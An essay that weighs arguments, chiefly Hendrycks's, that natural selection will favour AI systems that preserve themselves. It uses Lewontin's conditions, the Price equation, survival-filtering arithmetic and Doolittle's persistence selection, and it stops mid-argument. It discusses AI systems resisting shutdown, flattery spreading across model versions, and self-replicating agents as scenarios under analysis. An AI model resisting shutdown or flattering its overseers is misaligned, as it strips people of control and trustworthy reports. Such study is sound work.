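# Whether evolutionary selection applies to AI systems that do not copy themselves

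## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some researchers expect natural selection to act on AI systems much as it acts on living things, so that systems which keep themselves going eventually outnumber those that do not. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a prediction of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any job a person can. In conversations from 2016 to 2019, which *The Guardian* published in 2023, he said that if people fail to program such systems correctly, natural selection will "favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this remark at the start of *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in which they dispute the reasoning behind such predictions.

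In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a more rigorous version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies an existing biological definition of natural selection to AI. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will determine which AI systems spread, and that an AI that fails to preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to spread.

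Optimists have long argued that AI systems will lack a drive for survival or dominance because evolution did not make them. Boudry and Friederich distinguish two replies. The first is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents, however they came about, would seek survival and resources because these help them achieve very different goals. The second is that AI systems do undergo natural selection. Only the second reply is about evolution, but the two are easy to confuse because both imply that AI systems would resist shutdown.

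It is also the more puzzling of the two for AI systems in ordinary commercial use. A company trains a model, copies it onto its servers and withdraws it when a better one is ready, and the model plays no part in bringing this about. It is far from obvious why evolutionary reasoning should apply to something that neither reproduces nor acts to avoid disappearing.

### Five premises

Hendrycks bases his argument on the claims that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. Sutskever's remark is a simpler appeal to survival. The two versions of the argument break down into five premises.

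1. Systems that last longer become a larger share of what exists.
2. Traits can build up in this way without reproduction.
3. Alternatively, AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because others copy them.
4. The selection is strong enough to matter beside deliberate design.
5. It favours self-preservation at human expense.

Selection here means a change in what exists because some things last longer, or leave more copies, on account of their traits.

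The argument requires only one of premises 2 and 3, so refuting one of them is not enough. One popular objection, that selection requires reproduction, answers premise 2 but not premise 3, since a company that puts a model on ten thousand servers has reproduced it ten thousand times. Another is that people decide which systems to copy. Someone who raises this objection accepts premise 3 and must still show either that human choice leaves selection with little effect, contrary to premise 4, or that it steers selection towards harmless traits, contrary to premise 5.

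Premise 1 is close to arithmetic. If two kinds of system start in equal numbers, the kind that disappears more slowly will make up most of what remains. But a system can last without acting to preserve itself. A model might stay in service for years, for example, because its customers dislike change. Premise 5 is about behaviour, so a proponent who starts from premise 1 has to show that self-preserving behaviour helps AI systems last, and that it helps more than, say, being cheap to run.

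Hendrycks explicitly defines "selfish" behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, with no conscious intent. His list of traits that help an AI spread includes accuracy and efficiency as well as deception and self-preservation, so even on his account premise 5 depends on which of these traits prevail.

Premise 4 can hold to different degrees. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) calls his argument "a question of degree", unlike other arguments about AI risk, where the doubt is whether the hazard will arise at all. He says the intensity of evolution depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects plenty of both. But if the argument depends on intensity, showing that AI systems meet the formal conditions for natural selection settles little, because very weak selection meets them too.

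### Lewontin's conditions

Those formal conditions come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 set out what he took to be the logical skeleton of Darwin's argument. There are three:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differences in fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to later generations.

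Lewontin reworded his conditions more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the 1970 version alongside one from 1978, in which offspring inherit traits rather than fitness itself, the individuals belong to one species, and variants differ in how many offspring they leave. Survival no longer counts separately in that last clause. This change matters for an AI model that nobody copies, though it hardly matters for animals, which must survive to breed. Both versions mention offspring, so Premise 2 needs different conditions, such as those the philosopher Papale proposed in 2021, which do not require reproduction.

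Hendrycks keeps the three-part structure but loosens the heredity condition, which he calls retention, to require only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. He defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates. AI development easily meets the conditions in this form. Models differ in their goals and abilities, and customers with different needs have reason to fine-tune them (train them further for a particular use). Developers customise earlier versions, and one system can learn by imitating another. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Models also differ in fitness, since people adopt some widely and drop others. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies the conditions to AI development in the same way, but adds the qualification that people copy the models that seem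 useful to them.

Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* gives a more everyday example. Companies that run social media and streaming services keep and fine-tune the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention, and discontinue the ones that do not. The algorithms vary, their successors resemble them, and some have more successors than others, so all three conditions for selection hold even though no algorithm has copied itself or done anything to stay in use.

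Boudry and Friederich describe the three conditions as minimal criteria, which a population can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent. Biologists and philosophers have found cases in which a population meets all three but doesn't change, because selection is holding a mixture of types in balance. A population can also change without meeting all three. The encyclopedia gives the example of two variants that leave equal numbers of offspring, but one reproduces twice as fast. Similarly, two AI developers might each make one successor from every model, with one releasing twice a year and the other once.

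Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, found a gap that bears more directly on AI. Fitness can correlate with a trait in parents, and the trait in parents can correlate with the trait in offspring, without the population responding to selection. Suppose that models that flatter their users are, on average, popular, and that their successors, on average, flatter too. The popular flatterers may still have many successors from which the developer has trained out the flattery, while the unpopular ones have a few successors that keep it. Both correlations then hold, but flattery does not become more common. Okasha therefore sets a stricter condition, that parents with more offspring must have offspring with more of the trait.

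### Who does the copying

Lewontin required differences in survival and reproduction, and resemblance between parents and offspring, but he did not specify who or what does the reproducing. Richard Dawkins also left this open. He defined a replicator as anything in the universe of which copies are made, and an active replicator as one that has some influence on its probability of being copied. A model that people copy because it writes good code is an active replicator by this definition, even if it never copies itself.

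The same conditions therefore cover two cases. In self-replication, a system makes working copies of itself without a person or organisation deciding to copy it. In copying by others, people or other systems reproduce it, as when a company deploys, fine-tunes or imitates a model. In *Reply to Boudry*, the biologists and AI scholars Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish human-controlled "breeding" from an "ecosystem" in which evolution runs uncontrolled. According to the abstract of their earlier paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, humans in the breeder case impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction.

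The same test separates domestic animals from feral ones. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an animal is domesticated if people decide which animals mate, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own partners. AI systems could presumably be in between as well. An agent with permission to start further agents for a task makes copies by its own actions, but a person sets the limits and can withdraw the permission.

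Whether a system copies itself or people copy it matters most for premise 5. In a system that copies itself, any behaviour that yields more copies will spread, whether or not anyone wants it to. When people do the copying, a trait usually has to influence their decisions, by pleasing them, misleading them or making the system too much trouble to replace.

The two sides disagree less about self-replication than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also endorses the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues say that current systems have already copied themselves in experiments, but concede that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. The two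 sides still disagree about how near unsupervised reproduction and competition are, and about whether selection could produce dangerous traits while people still do the breeding.

### The Price equation

Conditions of the Lewontin kind give a yes or a no. To ask how much a trait will spread one needs a quantity, and both Hendrycks and his critics' literature turn to an equation that George Price published in 1972. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The selection part measures how far the trait goes together with fitness. The transmission part measures how far successors differ from whatever they came from. In symbols:

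W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait value of the i-th member of the population, and wᵢ is its fitness, or how much it contributes to the next period's population. W is the average fitness. ΔZ is the change in the average trait value, and Δzᵢ is the difference in trait value between the i-th member and the average of its successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high fitness and high trait values occur together. E is the average over the population.

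Harris (2026) derives the equation in a few short steps in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Weighting each type by its fitness relative to the average, wᵢ/W, gives the mix after selection. Replacing each type's trait value with the average value among its successors then gives the new population average. The difference between the new and old averages has two parts, one due to the weighting and one due to successors that differ from their predecessors.

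For example, suppose half of 100 AI models have some trait, and let z be 1 for a model with the trait and 0 for one without. Models with the trait have a fitness w of 1.2 and the others 0.8, so average fitness is 1. The average of w times z is half of 1.2, or 0.6. Subtracting the product of the averages of w and z, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. If every successor has the same z as its predecessor, the transmission term is zero and the trait's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting successors gives the same result, since the 50 models with the trait leave 60 successors and the other 50 leave 40.

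Now suppose that only half the successors of models with the trait keep it, or 30 of 60, and that no other successors gain it. Δz is −0.5 for a model with the trait and 0 for the others, so the transmission term is half of 1.2 × (−0.5), or −0.3. The selection term is still 0.1, so the total change is −0.2 and the trait's share falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

| | Perfect inheritance | Half the successors lose the trait |
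|---|---|---|
| Selection term | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Transmission term | 0 | −0.3 |
| Share with the trait afterwards | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average fitness afterwards | 1.04 | 0.92 |

With these numbers, the trait holds its share only if five in six successors keep it. A fitness advantage of 1.2 to 0.8 is large by most biological standards, so the example suggests that a developer who deliberately removes a trait could easily cancel selection in its favour. The selection term will be there again in the next round, however, so the developer would have to counter it again.

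The last row of the table relates to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As Harris states it, when successors are exact copies, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. The variance here is 0.04, so average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. When inheritance is imperfect, selection does not guarantee a fitter population, and in this example average fitness falls to 0.92.

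Selection also slows as a trait becomes common. If 90 of the 100 models already have it, the same two fitness values raise the share only from 0.90 to about 0.93, because few models lack it.

The arithmetic does not require reproduction. Suppose nobody copies any models, and after a year 60 per cent of the models with the trait are still in service, against 40 per cent of the rest. If each survivor counts as its own successor, the trait's share again rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although only half the models are left and none of them is new. Hendrycks notes that Price's equation requires similarity between one iteration and the next, but not copying or reproduction. He is right, but this generality weakens the equation as evidence. It can be written for any population whose members have successors, and a positive covariance shows only that fitness and the trait went together. The figures would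 be the same if the models with the trait had stayed in service because they came from the company with the largest sales force.

The equation is more useful for showing where people disagree. In Harris's model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, while the programs determine what those descendants are like. Human control therefore appears in the selection term but not in the transmission term. Developers today influence both terms, since they choose which model to build on and then deliberately change it. Premise 4 concerns whether selection matters much compared with design, and the answer depends largely on the relative size of the two terms.

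### What counts as an AI system

All of this assumes a population of things to count. The term "an AI system" may refer to at least five different kinds of thing, and survival and copying mean something different for each.

| Unit | What survival means | What copying means |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the file of learned numbers that defines a trained model | Someone keeps the file | Someone duplicates the file, exactly if they wish |
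| A running instance, one process that uses the weights | The process continues, with its working memory intact | Someone, or the instance, starts another process from the same weights or the same saved state |
| A model line, the succession of versions that a developer makes from, or with the help of, earlier ones | The developer goes on making versions | Another developer fine-tunes or imitates one of the versions and so starts a new branch |
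| A persona, a character that written prompts carry | Users or programs go on supplying the prompts to some model | People or programs pass the prompts on to other users or models |
| The developing firm | The firm stays in business and goes on making models | Rivals or new firms take over its methods |

The units can fare differently at the same time. When a company retires a model and archives the file, every running instance ends but the weights survive. Each instance of a popular chatbot lasts a few minutes, while the developer copies its weights onto more and more servers. Sutskever's phrase about systems that prioritise their own survival brings to mind a running instance that resists being switched off. But an instance that ran for an extra month would add nothing to the next version of the model unless something from that month affected what the developer chose to train or keep.

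Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning selection operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems under pressure to survive. Drexler adds that many current products use dozens of models for short tasks, with no unified entity that persists from one task to the next. Boudry concludes that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That seems right for a single instance but is less convincing for a line of successive models. Hendrycks observes that people who try to reward a model for telling the truth in fact reward it for saying what they believe to be true, and a developer who uses their ratings to decide which version to build on may pass the habit of pleasing them on to later versions. Flattery could then become more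 common in the line even though no instance benefits from it.

Other participants choose other units, often without saying so. The AI Safety Book treats information as the level at which selection acts on AI. On that view, a habit could spread from one company's model to another's by imitation, even if nobody copied either model's file. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) counts modified models or agents as the variants, and allows learned improvements to pass to later ones. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to look beyond the model to the agentic system through which it takes actions. This wider unit suits the persona and the running instance, whose continuity may depend more on stored prompts and memory than on any particular set of weights. If users moved a persona's prompts to a newer model, for example, the persona could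 outlive the model it began on.

The connection between survival and self-preservation is weakest for firms. A company may last because it retires its models promptly and sells better ones. Competition among companies would then reward those whose models are easiest to replace.

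## Filtering by survival: what extinction alone can do

Premise 1, that longer-lasting systems become a larger share of what exists, is easiest to assess for a group of things that never reproduce, never change and are never replaced. Some disappear sooner than others. This is filtering by survival, and it happens to buildings and radioactive atoms as well as to machines.

### Stable molecules and weathered granite

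In "The replicators", a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins first presents Darwin's survival of the fittest as a special case of a more general "survival of the stable". He counts a collection of atoms as stable if it lasts long enough, or is common enough, to be worth naming. Atoms that fall into a stable pattern tend to stay in it, so even before life existed, stable molecules would have lasted while unstable ones broke up. Dawkins calls this the earliest form of natural selection and says it "had to happen by definition".

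Dawkins is also clear that the survival of stable things explains little. Shaking atoms together with some energy might produce a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but a human body contains more than 10²⁷, and the age of the universe would be far too short to assemble one this way. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It consists of 574 amino acids in four chains, which fold into one exact shape. The shape is stable once the chains exist, but its stability does not explain how chains with that sequence came about. Dawkins explains complex things through molecules that copy themselves and occasionally make mistakes.

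The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used beaches as an example of the same filtering in his 1989 essay *Three Paradigms of Evolution*, quoted in the blog post *Van Valen on Darwinian physics* (2016). Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. Weathering turns the feldspar and mica into clay but does little to the quartz, which streams and currents carry along the shore. Most beaches are therefore what remains of eroded granite. Van Valen calls this natural selection in the nonliving world, and calls it creative because it forms a beach. He accepts that the lack of reproduction limits how flexibly such a collection of grains can evolve, but he thinks this limit should not be confused with selection itself.

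Van Valen specifies that the *average* resistance to weathering increases among the grains that survive. The average rises because the softer grains are gone, not because any grain of quartz on the beach has become harder than it was in the rock.

### A thousand systems over five years

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems are in service. Half are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance of shutdown each year, and half are durable, with a 10 per cent chance. These rates are invented for the example. The expected numbers, rounded, are as follows.

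| Year | Fragile systems left | Durable systems left | Durable share | Average yearly risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 250 | 450 | 64% | 24% |
| 2 | 125 | 405 | 76% | 19% |
| 3 | 63 | 365 | 85% | 16% |
| 4 | 31 | 328 | 91% | 13% |
| 5 | 16 | 295 | 95% | 12% |

Each year half of the fragile systems and nine-tenths of the durable ones survive, so the ratio of durable to fragile grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five years it is 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. Premise 1 is correct here, and the effect is large even without any copying or any system acting to stay in service.

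The effect also fades as the durable kind becomes common. The average chance of surviving the year rises by almost 6 percentage points in the first year, but by less than 1 point in the sixth.

Five years of filtering is not a gradual process of improvement, though it may look like one. The philosopher Karen Neander illustrated this with an imaginary device, the progressive sieve. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes it as a cylinder with a series of meshes across it, each finer than the one above. Someone pours in beads of different sizes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The last mesh alone would have let through exactly the same beads, even though the selection seems to happen in stages. Arthur therefore excludes the sieve from his account of cumulative selection, which requires a continual supply of new variation.

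The same applies to the shutdown example. If 3.1 per cent of fragile systems and 59 per cent of durable ones passed a single test, the expected number of each left would be the same as after five years of shutdowns. Changing the test from year to year would make no difference either. If one year's shutdowns removed the expensive systems and the next year's removed the insecure ones, the survivors would be the cheap and secure systems that were there at the start, in whichever order the shutdowns came.

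### What the filter leaves out

Durable systems make up 95 per cent of the survivors, but their number has fallen from 500 to 295, and the whole stock has shrunk from 1,000 to about 311. If nobody adds to it, the expected number left falls below one after 59 years. In such a case, the claim that durable systems "come to dominate" refers to their share, which can grow while their numbers and influence decline.

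Filtering also cannot produce a system more durable than the most durable ones at the start. The average yearly risk falls from 30 per cent towards 10 per cent, the lowest risk any system had at the start, and can never go lower.

A kind that is rare at the start may disappear before its durability makes much difference. If only one of the 1,000 systems is durable, the expected number of durable systems does not exceed the expected number of fragile ones until the twelfth year. By then, the expected number of surviving systems of both kinds is about 0.5, and there is a 72 per cent chance that the durable one has disappeared.

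In practice, companies keep releasing new systems, which weakens premise 1 in a different way. Suppose developers add 100 fragile and 100 durable systems every year, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The numbers settle when shutdowns equal arrivals, at 200 fragile systems and 1,000 durable ones. Fragile systems then make up a sixth of the total indefinitely. If developers instead add 500 fragile systems a year for every 100 durable ones, the two kinds end up equally common. Dawkins's definition of a stable thing allows for this. It covers raindrops, which have a name because new ones form so fast, although each is short-lived, as well as the Matterhorn, which has a name because it lasts. Premise 1 therefore needs the condition that longer-lasting kinds do not arrive more rarely.

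The most severe limit is that extinction cannot preserve a combination of traits that no system has, and rare combinations may be missing from the start. Suppose that a system would be almost impossible to shut down if it had ten particular features, and that each feature occurs in half of all systems, independently of the rest. On average, one system in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten. Each halving counts as one bit of information, so the combination amounts to 10 bits. If a combination occurs with probability p, the chance that at least one of N systems has it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 systems, this is about 62 per cent with ten features and about 0.1 per cent with twenty. A harsher filter would not change these probabilities.

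A larger stock helps only a little, because the stock must double for each extra feature. Arthur illustrates this with random guesses at a string of letters from a 26-letter alphabet. A billion guesses should find a string of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each should find one of about twelve. At one guess per second, finding a 23-letter phrase that Dawkins once used as a target would take around 10²⁵ years. Arthur applies the same reasoning to the suggestion that, with so many planets in the galaxy, one was bound to develop a self-regulating system that supports life by luck. The Milky Way has roughly a trillion stars, but a trillion candidates amount to only about 40 bits.

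All these calculations assume that features combine at random. In AI systems they generally do not, because developers choose some features and training produces others. A stock of 1,000 systems could well include one with an elaborate ability to resist shutdown, if training had given it that ability. Filtering would then help explain why the ability was more common among the survivors than in the original stock, but training would explain why it existed.

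### The objections of Okasha and Godfrey-Smith

In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Samir Okasha asks whether clades can undergo selection. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and clades do not reproduce. Okasha accepts that some clades go extinct sooner than others, but says that selection without reproduction "is not very interesting and will not lead to adaptations". He compares it to atoms with different probabilities of decay and buildings with different probabilities of demolition.

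The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion by considering population size. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he treats reproduction as central to Darwinism and considers it artificial to extend the theory to collections of things that do not reproduce. Without multiplication, one kind can do better than another only if the population shrinks. In a breeding population, a useful mutation spreads to many individuals, and the next useful mutation might occur in any of them. A population that gains no new members has fewer individuals each year in which this could happen. Godfrey-Smith concludes that selection without multiplication cannot help to explain where traits come from and is at most a "low-powered" Darwinian process.

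An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural selection does not count filtering by survival alone as natural selection. Children in a kindergarten class may select among sweets of different colours, but the entry argues that this is not natural selection because the sweets do not belong to lineages that reproduce. It also considers a harder case, modelled on the biologist Bernard Kettlewell's experiments with peppered moths in the 1950s. A researcher releases equal numbers of dark and light moths in a polluted wood, where birds spot the light ones more easily, and recaptures twice as many dark ones three days later. Kettlewell's method covered a part of the life cycle without reproduction, so it measured filtering by survival. The entry counts this as natural selection only if the dark moths go on to leave more offspring. If light moths had been twice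 as likely to survive the larval stage, the two differences would cancel out, and the same predation would not count as natural selection.

Whether to call such filtering natural selection is largely a matter of words. Van Valen and the encyclopedia could agree on every fact about quartz and still answer differently. Okasha and Godfrey-Smith both accept that differences in survival change the make-up of a collection, and neither gives any reason to doubt the figure of 95 per cent. Whether the process is uninteresting, as Okasha complains, depends on what one wants to know. A town that loses its wooden houses in a fire is left mostly with stone ones, and its next fire will probably do less damage, even though no house has adapted. Likewise, an operator left only with systems that are hard to shut down would have a practical problem, even if the process that left them is of little theoretical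 interest.

The objections are stronger against the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Filtering a fixed stock does not build up traits, so anyone arguing for adaptation without reproduction has to add a source of new variation. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle does this by arguing that things that persist can acquire further traits that help them persist. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) describes "selection by survival" as one of the two main types of persistence-based selection in this line of work.

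### What "the others go extinct" implies

Someone who defends the evolutionary argument by saying that the other systems will go extinct may mean that the survivors will look durable, that they will have become more durable, or that they will act to preserve themselves. In a fixed stock of systems, only the first of these claims follows.

Survival alone is weak evidence that a system has traits that helped it survive. If 1,000 systems each had the same 30 per cent risk of shutdown every year, about 168 would still be running after five years, all through luck. Favourable surroundings can have the same effect. In the encyclopedia entry's example, two equally vigorous types of plant happen to drop their seeds in different proportions on clean and lead-contaminated soil. One type leaves more seeds only because more of its seeds landed on clean soil. Similarly, an AI model may stay in service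 because its maker has the largest sales force.

The survivors have *become* more durable only if their own risk of shutdown has fallen. In the table, every system keeps the risk it started with. Yet shutdowns fall from 30 per cent of the stock in the first year to about 13 per cent in the fifth, and an analyst who saw only these yearly totals might suppose that the systems were learning to avoid shutdown. Separate records for each kind of system would show that the risk within each kind had not changed.

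Filtering by survival leaves durable things behind, but it doesn't show why they lasted, so it doesn't imply that survivors will act to preserve themselves. A lighthouse may stand for two hundred years because ships need it. People repaint it, replace its lamp and repair storm damage, while nearby buildings that nobody needs fall into ruin. The lighthouse does nothing to keep itself standing, and if ships no longer needed it, the harbour authority could demolish it without resistance. An AI system that is cheap to run and that many customers rely on could last for the same kind of reason. Its years of service would not show how it would behave if its operator tried to shut it down, because the operator had wanted to keep it running all that time.

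Talking about functions can mislead here. According to one popular account in philosophy, the function of a trait is whatever selection favoured it for. The philosopher Justin Garson extended this account to sorting among things that do not reproduce. Bourrat (2021) objects that the extended account seems to assign functions to things that intuitively have none. On that account, one might have to say that the hardness of quartz is *for* resisting the weather. Saying that a surviving AI system's traits are for survival is open to the same objection, and it also makes it sound as though the system were trying to survive.

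Suppose that 25 of the 500 durable systems resist shutdown and the other 475 last because they are useful. The resisters are 2.5 per cent of the original 1,000. If they face the same 10 per cent yearly risk as the useful systems, about 15 remain after five years and make up 4.7 per cent of the survivors. Their share grows because the fragile systems disappear faster, but the ratio of resisters to useful systems stays the same. If resistance halves their risk to 5 per cent, about 19 remain and their share is 6.1 per cent. If resistance instead alarms operators, who then shut down 30 per cent of the resisters each year, about four remain and their share falls to 1.4 per cent.

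## How adaptation can build up without reproduction

If the things being filtered never change, filtering cannot produce anything more durable than the most durable of them. Premise 2, that traits can build up without reproduction, therefore requires things that keep changing while they last. In 2014, W. Ford Doolittle argued that biospheres do this. He was defending a version of the Gaia hypothesis, which says that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that natural selection could not have adapted the Earth's biosphere, because there is only one, with no offspring and no rivals. Doolittle answered that a biosphere keeps evolving internally while it persists, and that the biospheres that have lasted longest are likely to have accumulated features that help them last.

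An invented example shows how this differs from a filter. Suppose that 1,000 identical AI systems each have a 20 per cent risk of shutdown in the first year, and that the survivors then change at random. One in ten gains a feature that halves its yearly risk, one in ten gains a feature that doubles it, and the rest stay the same. Of the 800 survivors, 80 now have a risk of 10 per cent. About 72 of these survive the second year, and when they change at random again, about seven halve their risk to 5 per cent. That is lower than any system's risk at the start, and no system has reproduced.

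After three years, the expected number of systems with three halvings is only about 0.7, because nothing copies the seven that had two. Okasha and Godfrey-Smith had this kind of weakness in mind when they dismissed selection without reproduction.

Doolittle thought the charge of weakness missed his claim. He was predicting only that long-lasting, evolving things would tend to have features that promote persistence, whatever produced those features. In a biosphere, he expected most of them to arise through ordinary reproductive selection at a lower level and to help the whole by coincidence. Viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA) move genes between bacteria because this spreads the viruses and plasmids. The traffic in genes also lets bacterial populations adjust quickly to new conditions, which keeps the planet's nutrient cycles running.

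This reply preserves the prediction, but it still relies on reproduction at a lower level to explain where the features came from. Doolittle also noted that his argument does not apply to everything that persists. Atoms do not become more durable with age, and buildings do only if their managers deliberately improve them. AI systems in service are more like buildings than biospheres in this respect, because the people who maintain them make most of the changes.

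Doolittle tried a second defence with a thought experiment. If we trace one living bacterium back through its direct ancestors and ignore all the cells that died out, we see a single line that picked up one helpful mutation after another. Had that line been the only one, such a run of luck would have been extremely improbable, but the bacterium exists, so the run must have happened. Doolittle admitted that this comes close to anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that we are here to ask. Arthur and Wilkinson accept persistence as an important mechanism but call selection by survival, in its simplest form, an "almost, tautological" observation. They think it explains much only when the persisting things also change. Hindsight does not help forecast AI, because nobody can say in advance which system will be the lucky one.

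### Groves, prions and a tank of bacteria

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard looked for this sort of adaptation in plants. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), he proposed measuring fitness by how long lineages persist. His best-known example is the quaking aspen. An aspen can reproduce by seed, but it also sends out underground runners that come up as new trunks. The trunks share one root system, which carries nutrients between them, so a grove that looks like a forest is a single plant. Some groves have lasted for thousands of years by growing in this way.

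Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, agrees that a grove can adapt but doubts that it does so without reproduction. New trunks grow from old ones and resemble them, and some trunks send up more successors than others. The grove is therefore also a population of trunks, and it grows through their reproduction. If the trunks could not reproduce, the grove would age and eventually die.

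Groves do age in at least one way. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, estimated the ages of aspen clones from their genes and found that male fertility declines significantly as a clone gets older. A long-lived thing need not improve in every respect. A grove can spread by its roots without pollen, so its survival may do little to maintain its male fertility.

Papale proposes rewriting Lewontin's conditions without mentioning parents or offspring. Selection in a minimal form needs variation that affects fitness, together with "memory", a correlation between a population's earlier and later mix of traits. These two conditions are enough to change the mix. New adaptations also require "regeneration", the population's ability to maintain or increase its size by any process that produces more members.

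Papale borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau to show that memory does not depend on parents passing on their traits. A machine synthesises a batch of bacteria, exposes them to hardship, records which kinds do well, and uses the record to synthesise the next batch. The bacteria improve from batch to batch although none has a parent. A developer that trains each new model from scratch, guided by how the previous ones performed, does much the same. But the machine does all the copying, so the example supports premise 3 (that AI systems undergo selection because others copy them) better than premise 2.

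The main published reply to Charbonneau and Papale is Zhang and Li (2025), *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*. Zhang and Li grant that differences in persistence alone can produce a weak kind of selection, but they dispute that anything as complex as an eye could arise without parents and offspring. They also go through the biological cases that Charbonneau and Papale cite. One is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argued that prions have no parents because the cell manufactures the protein. Zhang and Li answer that the cell manufactures only the normal protein. A new prion appears when an existing prion imposes its shape on a normal protein, so the existing prion is its parent.

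That seems right about prions, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an actual biological case. It settles less about AI development, which is at least as close to culture as to biology. Zhang and Li restrict their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution needs lineages.

Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, ask how a group could replace its losses without itself reproducing. A chemostat is a tank into which fresh nutrients flow while the culture drains out at the same rate. Their imaginary chemostat holds one litre, and its population grows from a single bacterium to about a billion cells, then stays at that size. In each round of division, on average, a quarter of the cells leave two descendants in the tank, half leave one and a quarter leave none.

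Any cell together with all its descendants forms a subclone. A subclone cannot reproduce; it can only grow, shrink or be washed out of the tank. Given enough time, every cell in the tank will descend from just one of the billion cells present today, so only one of today's billion subclones will remain. The tank stays full throughout because the surviving subclones grow to replace the lost ones. New mutations then mark out new subclones within the remaining one, and the process repeats, so improvements can build up over many rounds.

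A subclone may win because its cells divide faster, but Neto and Doolittle describe other ways to last. Some bacteria stick to the wall of the tank, where the outflow does not reach them, and a subclone that does this could outlast faster-dividing ones. Other subclones might last because they mutate more often and occasionally produce a mutation that saves them, or because their cells supply one another with nutrients. The model is an analogy for clades. Neto and Doolittle cite a study of about 50,000 genera of living and fossil marine animals, which found that ecologically varied clades were better protected against extinction.

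They acknowledge that the levels are dependent, since no subclone would persist unless its cells reproduced. But they argue that one can explain a subclone's success without knowing which mutation caused it, much as a historian might explain the First World War by the system of alliances and leave out the assassin's aim. Arthur and Wilkinson make the more practical objection that the chemostat exists only as a verbal description. They point to similar models of microbes in flasks that researchers have simulated, and say that Doolittle's models would be more convincing if he had formulated them precisely and solved or simulated them.

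A line of AI models could persist as a clade does, with new versions replacing retired ones. It would then depend on people to make those versions, as the subclone depends on its cells. The aspen and the chemostat show that something that never reproduces can adapt, as long as something inside it reproduces.

### Arthur's recipe

Arthur tries to do without reproduction at any level, and without a population either. He starts with a single entity that has a set of features, and calls the values of those features at a given moment its state. The entity undergoes cumulative selection if three conditions hold:

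1. Its features keep changing at random.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. The changes are slow enough to stay below an "error threshold", above which the entity loses useful features too fast to build on them.

Arthur claims that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, and that Lewontin's conditions are a special case. For finches, the entity is the whole population and its features are the beaks of its members. The resemblance between parents and offspring keeps variation below the threshold.

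He also applies the recipe to Pando, a quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares. A new trunk can come up only within 30 to 40 metres of an old one, so a patch of good soil that has trunks tends to gain more. If new trunks came up anywhere in the grove, each would reach good soil only by luck, and the density of trunks there would not build up.

The mathematics comes from a simpler case, a combination lock, which Arthur adapts from Dawkins and Neander. The lock has L wheels, each showing one of b letters, and opens when they spell a target phrase. The target stands for some complex feature that already exists, and Arthur asks how long a random process would take to reach it. He does not suppose that evolution aims at targets.

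With a random search, someone spins all the wheels on every try and must get the whole phrase at once. Each try succeeds with probability 1/b^L, so the expected number of tries is b^L. With a cumulative search, a wheel that shows the right letter stays put while the others keep changing. At each step, a wrong wheel changes with probability μ, and the new letter is right with probability 1/b, so the chance of correcting that wheel is p = μ/b.

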